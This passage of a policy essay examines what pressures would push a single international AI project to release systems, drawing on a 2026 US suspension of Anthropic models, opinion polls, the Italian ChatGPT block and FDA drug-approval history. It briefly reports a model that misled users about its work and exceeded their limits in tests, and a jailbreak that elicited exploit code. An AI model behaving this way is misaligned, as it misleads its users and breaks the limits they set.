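In 2026, the governments that MacAskill proposes as founders argued over access to two American systems. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations restricted access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

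European officials wanted access too. On 7 May, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and wanted a full picture of the risks to European companies and consumers. He denied that access itself was the issue, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). By early June, Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. One unresolved question was how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model, according to the Romanian outlet Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

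Anthropic had also told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission. Washington reportedly opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general (Mint, *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*). So Anthropic was willing to widen access and the Commission was asking for it, but the US government had the final decision.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, passed risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, along with some legitimate scientific work (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was released only to Glasswing partners.

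Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

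The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

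Its objection shows that after release, the number of existing users becomes an argument against withdrawing a system, even though it is no evidence that the system is safe. A single government still withdrew this one within hours, without needing the votes of six founders.

The EU first responded that the controls should not discriminate, as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported. On 15 June, the first evening of the G7 leaders' summit in Evian, France, several delegations raised the matter with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that the stated purpose was stronger cyber defence against rivals such as China, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted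 partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

The summit ended without an agreement. Washington also turned down a request for a separate bilateral exemption, according to *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, published by the French technology site Clubic. By then about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had lost the model they were using to check power, water, health and telecommunications systems for flaws.

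Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages, beginning on 26 June, when the US government let more than 100 US companies and institutions use it again. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

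The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

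Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often in everyday programming. The company says that weaker models could already find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension removed little danger, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

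It is hard to know whether foreign pressure shortened the suspension. Lutnick gave Anthropic's commitments as the reason for ending it, and American customers had lost the model too. Foreign governments waited much longer when they asked for something the American public was not asking for. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over its international partners' access to Mythos 5. ENISA received that model only in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

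By then the US government had increased its control over restricted access. In July CNBC reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

In September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, though Mint noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models.

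The British case matters for a joint project because the institute wanted to test the models, and testing could have made a release safer. If one member can decide when the others see a system, the others may have to vote on its release using only that member's tests. Even if four founders had the power to block a release, they might not have enough information to know that they should.

### Economic benefits, cyber defence and dependence

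The governments in this dispute gave quite different reasons for wanting access.

| Who asked | What they wanted | Main reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, from May | Information about Mythos and a chance to assess it | Risks to European companies and consumers | ENISA got Mythos 5 in September |
| Ursula von der Leyen and Friedrich Merz, at the G7 | The best models for citizens, companies and all countries | Economic use | Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July |
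| Narendra Modi, at the G7 | Unrestricted access for democracies | Protection of critical infrastructure | No agreement at the summit |
| Emmanuel Macron, at the G7 | Wider access that Washington could not suddenly cut off | Fear of dependence | Washington kept the power to reimpose controls |

Von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Merz, the German chancellor, made the economic argument most clearly. She told the G7 that it was in both sides' interest for Europe's citizens and companies to use the best models safely, and she described the EU as a leading market for industrial AI. Merz wanted the technology's potential to be available to every country, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). This demand pressure would remain if America had the only developer. It would probably be stronger, because firms would have fewer alternatives. A European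 firm that lost Fable 5 in June could still turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model.

Demand for cyber defence would probably be less urgent under a monopoly. Banks and power companies wanted Mythos 5 partly because they expected attackers to have similar tools soon. A Commission spokesman who welcomed the prospect of access in June said that more such models were coming. A secure monopoly would remove much of this reason for haste, since no other developer could supply the attackers. Some urgency would remain, because criminals might steal the system or misuse it through an API. Defenders would also need time with the system before a general release, which a project could give them through restricted access.

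Fear of dependence could make governments press either harder or less hard for release. Macron, the French president, warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Some European lawmakers called that power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own supply. The European Commission had recently announced plans for "gigafactories", large computing centres that would give Europe its own capacity. A government with this fear may prefer a system it controls, even if a faster one is available. Under a monopoly, it would have more to fear and fewer alternatives, so it might demand a vote, a copy of the weights or a domestic programme before it asked for an earlier release.

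Competition also gave American officials a reason to restrict access, as well as to build quickly, because they worried that military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia would misuse the models. They could also use the systems themselves while other countries waited. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, developers can voluntarily offer their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. In a joint project, the American government might be in no hurry to vote for release if its own agencies already had the system, and under MacAskill's rules the other members could not outvote it.

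## What citizens and firms ask for

Governments that press for an early release can say they speak for their citizens and companies. Yet most people in rich countries tell pollsters they would like the pace of AI to slow down. The same people use AI more every year, and companies have begun to organise their work around it.

### What people say about speed

In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults how fast AI was advancing, and only 2% said "too slowly" (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Other recent polls point the same way. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) report two of them. A third is in the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation.

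Unlike those questions, two others gave people a reason to prefer one pace over another. One was in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and the other in a Fox News report by Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Poll | People asked | Choice they faced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
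| Fox News, January 2026, via RealClearPolling | US voters | Too quickly, too slowly or the right pace | 59% too quickly, 33% right pace, 6% too slowly |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026, via Tech Newsday | Americans | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Ipsos, March 2026, via Public Citizen | Americans | AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree |
| Harris, 2025, via Axios | Americans | Go slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, or go quickly to speed breakthroughs, even with mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
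| Fox News, December 2025, via Balara | US registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |

The last two questions are the most relevant to a project without rivals. The Harris question gave breakthroughs as the reason for speed, which is demand pressure, while the Fox question gave staying ahead of China, which is race pressure. In each poll, only about a fifth of respondents favored speed. The comparison is rough because the samples and wording differ, and both questions lean toward caution, since few people object to getting something right the first time. Still, the results don't suggest that Americans find breakthroughs a much better reason to hurry than staying ahead of China.

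Opinion also seems fairly stable. According to Public Citizen, 72% of voters told YouGov in August 2023 that they preferred slowing AI development. That is close to the 71% who called the pace too fast in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of American adults using ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%.

People in emerging economies are more enthusiastic about AI than people in advanced economies. In Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to think AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to feel nervous. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies use AI more, trust it more and report more benefits from it, even after allowing for age and education. China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia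 and the United Arab Emirates fit this pattern most consistently. The gap also appears in the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022). In a 25-country Pew Research Center survey, however, people were on balance more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

These findings suggest that a slow project would meet the most impatience in countries like India and Nigeria, although they cover views on benefits, trust and nervousness, not whether people want faster releases. All nine founders in MacAskill's plan are high-income countries, so the people keenest on AI would live mostly in countries without a vote. Their governments would have to press for release from outside the project.

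### What people do

Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and that 24% use them every day. The wording of the question changed between the two surveys, so the size of the increase is approximate. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used them to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%.

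Among employed Americans, 38% use chatbots at work. In the countries Ipsos surveyed, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time on the job in the past year. Workers' answers are only a rough guide to what their employers have adopted, because some workers use chatbots on the job that their employer never bought.

Younger Americans use ChatGPT more than older Americans do, but they are more pessimistic about AI. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Among adults under 30, 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Gallup (2026) also reports that young adults have become more negative about AI while continuing to adopt it.

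People can find their current chatbot useful and still want its successors to come more slowly. Only 2% of American adults think AI is advancing too slowly, so even if all of them use chatbots, they would make up only about 4% of chatbot users.

She may also benefit from her own use while disliking what everyone's use does to jobs or privacy. If she gave up the chatbot, she would lose something and those problems would barely change. Survey results from Gottfried and colleagues fit this explanation: 40% of adults expect AI to be bad for society and 16% expect it to be good, while 31% expect it to be bad for them personally and 23% expect it to be good. An employee who would happily see the whole profession slow down may also use the best tool available to keep up with colleagues who use it.

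Pollsters ask people about slowing AI in the future, and rarely about giving up products they already have. A monopolist that kept its existing systems in service while testing the next one would therefore be doing roughly what most Americans say they want. In the release model above, B would then be only the extra benefit of the new system over the old one.

### What pollsters have not tested

The Harris question mentions that delay has a cost, but "breakthroughs" is vague, and every respondent saw the same wording. Most surveys leave the cost out. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, measured support for slowing AI with three statements, each rated on a seven-point scale. Respondents said whether they supported public campaigns to slow AI development, whether they supported government regulation that slows it, and whether they opposed such regulation. Their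 answers don't show whether someone who agreed strongly with the first two would change her mind on hearing that slowing AI would delay a cancer drug by two years.

No published survey experiment appears to have measured how much support for waiting falls when a random half of respondents are told what people would lose from delay, in cures or income.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) offers an indirect hint from attitudes to military AI. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and measured belief in AI's benefits and belief in its risks separately. People who saw more benefits supported military uses much more. People who saw more risks also supported them more, contrary to what the researchers expected. If attitudes to civilian AI worked the same way, news of a likely cure would change opinion more than news of a danger. But these are correlations, and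 Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents saw military AI as a strategic necessity. That reason for accepting danger depends on having an enemy, so it would be much weaker for a project with no rivals.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe an international project that has a working system and ask whether it should release the system now or test it for another year. They would tell a random third of respondents how many deaths the delay might cause, another third how much income it might cost, and the rest neither. Half of each third would also learn how much a year of testing would lower the risk of a catastrophe, making six groups. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for waiting from 77% to 72% would require about 1,200 people per group, or 7,200 in all, fewer than Jungherr and colleagues surveyed. The researchers could then offer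 to forward each person's answer to an elected representative. The number who accepted would give some idea of how hard people would press for what they said they wanted.

### Losing a tool and never getting one

Without experiments, the evidence comes from a few cases in which people lost access to a system or did not get one they expected. The best studied case is in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train it. The block ended about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns. ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the block began, but Italian developers were already complaining online that they had lost an essential part of their working day.

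Within three weeks of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers had halved for two working days. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. The figure came from a single measure, the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a new version of a program on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of the same users' output showed no clear change.

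The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems that users had reported in their code. Less experienced programmers did more and better work after the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the chatbot may have been giving these programmers faulty code or distracting them.

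The losses were clearer over a longer period. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months. They found that losing ChatGPT cut programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices' productivity fell most, the reverse of the earlier finding. Four months is a better period for judging a long delay than four days, since a programmer may need weeks to finish a piece of work. But ChatGPT was blocked in only one of the three countries, so anything else that happened to Italian programmers that month could have affected the result.

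Many Italians got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the first working day, searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale. Over the week, the use of Tor bridges, which disguise a connection in a way that is harder to detect, rose by about 9%. Programmers also still had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and other chatbots. With these alternatives, they had little reason to organise a protest. If a monopolist withheld a system from everyone, people who wanted it would have none of these options and would have to complain.

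Users who lost GPT-4o, by contrast, got a more capable model in its place. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warmth and way of writing, and they protested so loudly that OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It went ahead despite more protests, but a small group with strong feelings had kept a model that OpenAI considered obsolete available for six more months.

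OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because, in internal tests, it misled users about what it had done and exceeded the limits they had set. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The first reports show little sign of customer anger. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, the reviewer would "rather wait" for an AI that is honest about its work. Sentiment about OpenAI on Stocktwits, a social network for investors, was negative, but few people were posting.

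Officials were pressing for more restraint. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. In June, by contrast, several governments had complained within days about the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which people were already using.

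This is consistent with the idea that people resist losing a tool more than they resent never receiving one, but GPT-6.1 Astra was easy to hold back. Its predecessor had come out weeks before, and Anthropic released a competing model the same day OpenAI shelved Astra. Astra's faults would also have annoyed its customers. A system that worked perfectly for its buyers but could help someone else make a weapon would be much harder to hold back, because the buyers would gain from its release and other people would bear most of the danger.

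There is still good reason to expect the difference, because experiments often find that people mind a loss about twice as much as they value an equal gain. Suppose that the benefits of a new system put pressure of 3 on a project to release it, and that taking the same system away would provoke pressure of 6. An expected harm of 4 would then be enough to stop the project from releasing the system, but not enough to make the project withdraw it once it was in use. Public feeling would make a release hard to reverse even under a treaty that let a simple majority withdraw a system.

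The same reasoning applies to promised release dates. Someone who has planned around an October release may experience a delay as a loss even though they have never used the system, so a project that announces no dates gives people less to lose.

### What firms want

A company that depends on a model has more to lose than most individual users. Its staff have written instructions for that model, tested its answers and built software around its behavior. Replacing it means repeating much of that work. If the estimate by Bonabi and colleagues held for paid programmers, a company with 1,000 of them would lose the output of 64 if it lost its chatbot. The estimate dates from 2023, when the tools were far weaker.

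This dependence makes firms oppose the withdrawal of a system they use, but it gives them only a weak reason to demand the next one. Some would prefer the next one to come late. A company that has just rebuilt its customer service around one model may have to start again when a better one appears, while a competitor that waited can go straight to it.

Firms that have already invested in using a system that does not yet exist are in the opposite position. If a company has spent $50 million on a laboratory that needs the next system to run it, and its capital costs 10% a year, each year of delay costs it $5 million, not including salaries. It may also have told its investors when to expect revenue. Firms would make such investments under a monopoly too, and might make more of them, because they would all be planning around the same release.

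Companies can also organise more easily than citizens. Suppose a year's delay costs 100 million people $20 each and ten companies $100 million each. The people lose $2 billion in total, twice as much as the companies. But hardly anyone will lobby over $20, whereas each company could sensibly spend several million dollars on lobbying. Ministers would therefore hear mostly about the companies' losses, even though the public's are larger. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why small groups with large stakes succeed politically.

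The dangers of release are spread even more thinly than the benefits. A small chance of catastrophe threatens no group in particular, so the people who would gain from more testing are also poorly organised. Some organised groups, such as professions whose work the system could replace, would press for delay. They might well succeed for a time, but they would be arguing about jobs, and a government could satisfy them with compensation without making the system any safer.

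Merging AI developers into a single project would at least end lobbying by rival developers. Developers that compete for customers now have their own reasons to oppose rules that slow them down, and after a merger they would have no market share to defend. Their business customers, suppliers and investors could still lobby against such rules.

### Whether public opinion would act as a brake

If almost two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, voters might slow a single project down rather than hurry it. This is a serious objection to the claim that demand for AI's benefits would replace the pressure of racing against rivals. A project controlled by member governments should be more sensitive to public opinion than a private company, and caution has support on both sides of American politics. In one of the polls that Public Citizen collected, 76% of voters, including 71% of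 Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also describes concern about AI as bipartisan, and says that whichever party convinces the public that its approach is right could benefit.

Public opposition already has some influence over data centres. YouGov (2026) found that 60% of Americans would oppose one in their community and 24% would support it. A poll described by RealClearPolling found that support would drop to 12% if a data centre added $50 to monthly energy prices. A data centre's drawbacks are visible, the people affected live near one another, and local officials can often refuse permission. Such opposition would mainly delay the training of new systems. It could also affect how widely a project releases a finished system, since serving hundreds of millions of people takes many more computers than serving a few laboratories.

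A decision to release a finished system has none of those features. No town has to approve it, and people who want to wait would have to persuade a council of foreign ministers. Balara reports that voters who favour careful development also disagree about who should regulate AI. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lack confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. These doubts could also count against an international project, though they might lead people to demand stricter checks on it rather than a faster release.

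Recent American experience also suggests that majority support for caution can have little effect on national policy. President Trump promised not to put the brakes on AI at a time when most voters thought it was moving too fast. A single worldwide project might respond better to the same opinion because it would not be racing China. But politicians can safely ignore a majority that feels only mildly about an issue and votes on others, whether or not the country has a foreign rival.

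Much of the support for waiting is also conditional. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That view would put strong pressure on a project to wait if it admitted its tests were going badly. But most voters could not check the tests themselves, so the pressure would weaken as soon as the project announced that its system had passed.

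## When the cost of waiting becomes visible

Most people who tell pollsters that AI should slow down don't know what they would lose from a delay, and they may never find out. Journalists can find the people hurt by a harmful system after its release, and courts can compensate them. But if a project holds back a useful system, a man may die of a disease it would have helped to cure, and his family won't connect his death with the project. Almost all the losses in Bostrom's estimate of the harm from delay fall on people like him.

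The release rule, B > S, needs a small change to allow for this. Suppose people notice only a share v of the benefit they lose by waiting (B) and a share w of the harm that more testing would prevent (S), and the project responds to what people notice. It then releases when

vB > wS

Suppose the harm from delay is B = 6 and the harm from release is S = 4, so releasing is the better choice. If people notice all of the harm from release but only a fifth of the harm from delay, the project compares 1.2 with 4 and waits. It would release only if they noticed more than two-thirds of the harm from delay. The opposite mistake is also possible. If B = 3 and S = 4, the project should wait. But if people notice 90% of the harm from delay and only half of the harm from release, perhaps because that harm is slow or hard to trace, the project compares 2.7 with 2 and releases.

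Drug approval offers the best evidence on what changes v. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, has no competitor there, and for sixty years critics have accused it of both haste and delay. The FDA approves products that other organizations develop, whereas a single AI developer would both build its systems and decide whether to release them. A drug company knows that its product exists, has spent money on it, and complains when the FDA is slow. The AI developer's staff might be keen to release what they had built, but no outside applicant would tell the public that a finished system was waiting.

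### Thalidomide and the missing drugs

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, repeatedly found the safety data incomplete and asked for more. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected some 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. In October 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

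*Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, from the American free-market advocacy group CEI, notes that thalidomide's problem was safety, not effectiveness. It also cites a commentary arguing that Kelsey's honours taught other officials that they would get no credit for saving lives by acting quickly. CEI campaigns for lighter regulation, but this description of the incentive is fair, because the people an official saves by approving a good drug a year early will never know they were in danger.

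The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the invisible side in 1973. He found that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated that the law cost consumers the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases, even after allowing for the useless drugs it kept off the market.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell abroad, and that counting new drugs gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation explained only part of the American fall.

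Peltzman's figure persuaded economists, but it concerned drugs that nobody had ever seen. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, made a more concrete comparison by listing medicines that British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not. He called this gap the "drug lag". His list included practolol, a heart drug that he thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. People waiting for a drug can therefore see its benefits in another country before its harms are known.

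Delay can also prevent a product from being developed, which leaves the patients who would want it with nothing to ask for. A study by Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, summarised by the Mercatus Center, looked at drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where FDA reviews took longer.

### People who knew they were waiting

People with AIDS did know what they were waiting for. In September 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with only one on the drug. The FDA approved AZT six months later. Patients then wanted other experimental drugs on similar terms, and many did not expect to live through an ordinary review.

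In October 1988 more than a thousand people from ACT UP, an activist group, surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested over 170 of them. Eight days later the agency announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. Officials had been preparing the procedures for months, so the protest was not the only cause. By 1992 the FDA was also willing to approve some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as changes in a patient's blood, before a trial had shown that the drugs prolonged life.

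Activists sometimes asked for more testing instead of speed. After a large European trial found in 1993 that starting AZT early did not help people live longer, some activists worried that they were taking drugs without knowing whether they worked. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a larger trial of saquinavir, a new kind of AIDS drug, before approving it. Other activists were furious. Well-informed beneficiaries can therefore press for better tests as well as earlier release, especially if they will be the ones taking the risk.

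In 2002, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for the same influence across many diseases by studying review times for 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved a drug sooner if the richest organisation representing people with the disease it treated had more money, and if the media covered the disease more. Approval times also varied with the number of such organisations, but not linearly. Part of the association may arise because serious diseases with promising treatments attract both donations and journalists.

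Carpenter (2004) argues in *Protection without Capture* that organised patients raise a regulator's cost of waiting. In his formal model, a regulator learns about a product while it waits and must choose when to stop, and it faces more pressure over products whose consumers are better organised. The model is meant to explain how large companies could seem to enjoy the regulator's favour without having any hold over it, for example by developing drugs for patients who already have a strong lobby. A single AI project choosing which uses to open first might show a similar bias towards the diseases with the best-organised patients.

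### A deadline makes delay easy to see

According to Olson (2002), the FDA took an average of about two and a half years to review a new drug between 1980 and 1992. Complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led Congress to pass the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies would pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA would aim to decide on nine in ten applications within six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten months in 1997. Critics thought the law made the agency dangerously dependent on the companies it regulated (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008).

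Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals bunched before the deadline. Using records of 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they calculated how likely the agency was to approve a still-pending drug in a given month. For priority drugs under the new law, this rate was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

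They then checked what happened to 337 drugs from the deadline years once the drugs were on sale. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the most serious kind of safety label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs.

The FDA had sharply disputed an earlier version of this finding. In March 2008 Carpenter and two co-authors reported severe safety problems in 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of others. Janet Woodcock, the agency's director of drug evaluation, said that it would not approve a drug before it was ready and that the deadlines were only guidelines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official,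 also said that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline (Carpenter had counted fewer than a third), according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five warnings, but he also found errors in the FDA's records. With corrected data, 15% of the drugs approved near the deadline had a severe problem, compared with 5% of the rest, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline would have had a severe problem instead of about thirteen.

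Difficult drugs take longer to review, which might explain some of that difference. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and these should have been the most difficult of all. Regulators can also rush when no law sets a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, without any quota that would explain it. Patients who took those drugs suffered more hospitalisations and deaths. About a fifth of all approvals come in December, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020).

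Deadlines gave an agency that had learned from thalidomide to fear bad approvals a reason to hurry. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see a missed deadline, and that the penalty, which could be tens of millions of dollars in fees, is certain and quick. A worse decision is hard to measure, and any harm from it may appear only years later, if ever. A deadline thus reverses the usual asymmetry by making delay easier to see than a bad decision. A single AI project that promised its member governments a system by a certain date could expect the same bunching of decisions around the deadline, and the same temptation to leave the last safety questions for later.

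The deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had taken away at most 56,000. This balance depends on a bad drug doing only limited, reversible harm. The FDA can withdraw a pill that damages some patients' hearts, and most of the people who took it will recover or never fall ill.

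Much of the speed may also have come from the money rather than the deadlines. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff. Average approval times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, and by that estimate about 425 extra staff would account for the whole fall. Hiring more testers could likewise speed up an AI project under pressure, provided it lacked testers rather than knowledge of what to test.

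### Vaccines in December 2020

The wait for COVID-19 vaccines was unusually visible because nearly every adult in the world knew they were in the queue. Britain's regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and nurses began giving it six days later. Americans and Europeans could watch this on television while their own regulators were still reviewing the data.

On 11 December President Trump called the FDA a "big, old, slow turtle" on Twitter. The Washington Post reported that his chief of staff had told the agency's head, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed this, saying the White House had only encouraged him to work quickly. The FDA authorised the vaccine that evening, although it had apparently planned to do so the next morning.

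Europe's regulator had promised an opinion on the vaccine by 29 December. Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, publicly demanded one before Christmas. The regulator then moved its meeting to 21 December, saying it had received more data from the companies, and the European Commission authorised the vaccine the same day.

Trump's demand gained Americans a few hours, and Spahn's may have gained Europeans eight days. Neither changed the evidence that the companies had to provide. In September the White House had held up an FDA guideline that asked for about two months of safety data after the second dose. The agency published it anyway in October, which meant that no vaccine would be ready before the presidential election. The trials were complete by December, so only the last stage of the review could be hurried. If nobody knows what a complete set of tests for an AI system would be, its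 testing has no clear end, and pressure to release the system could cut that testing short.

### Large benefits that moved few politicians

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. The inventors published their work in 2000, and *Time* magazine put one of them on its cover with the claim that the rice could save a million children a year. Yet the Philippines did not allow farmers to grow it until 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

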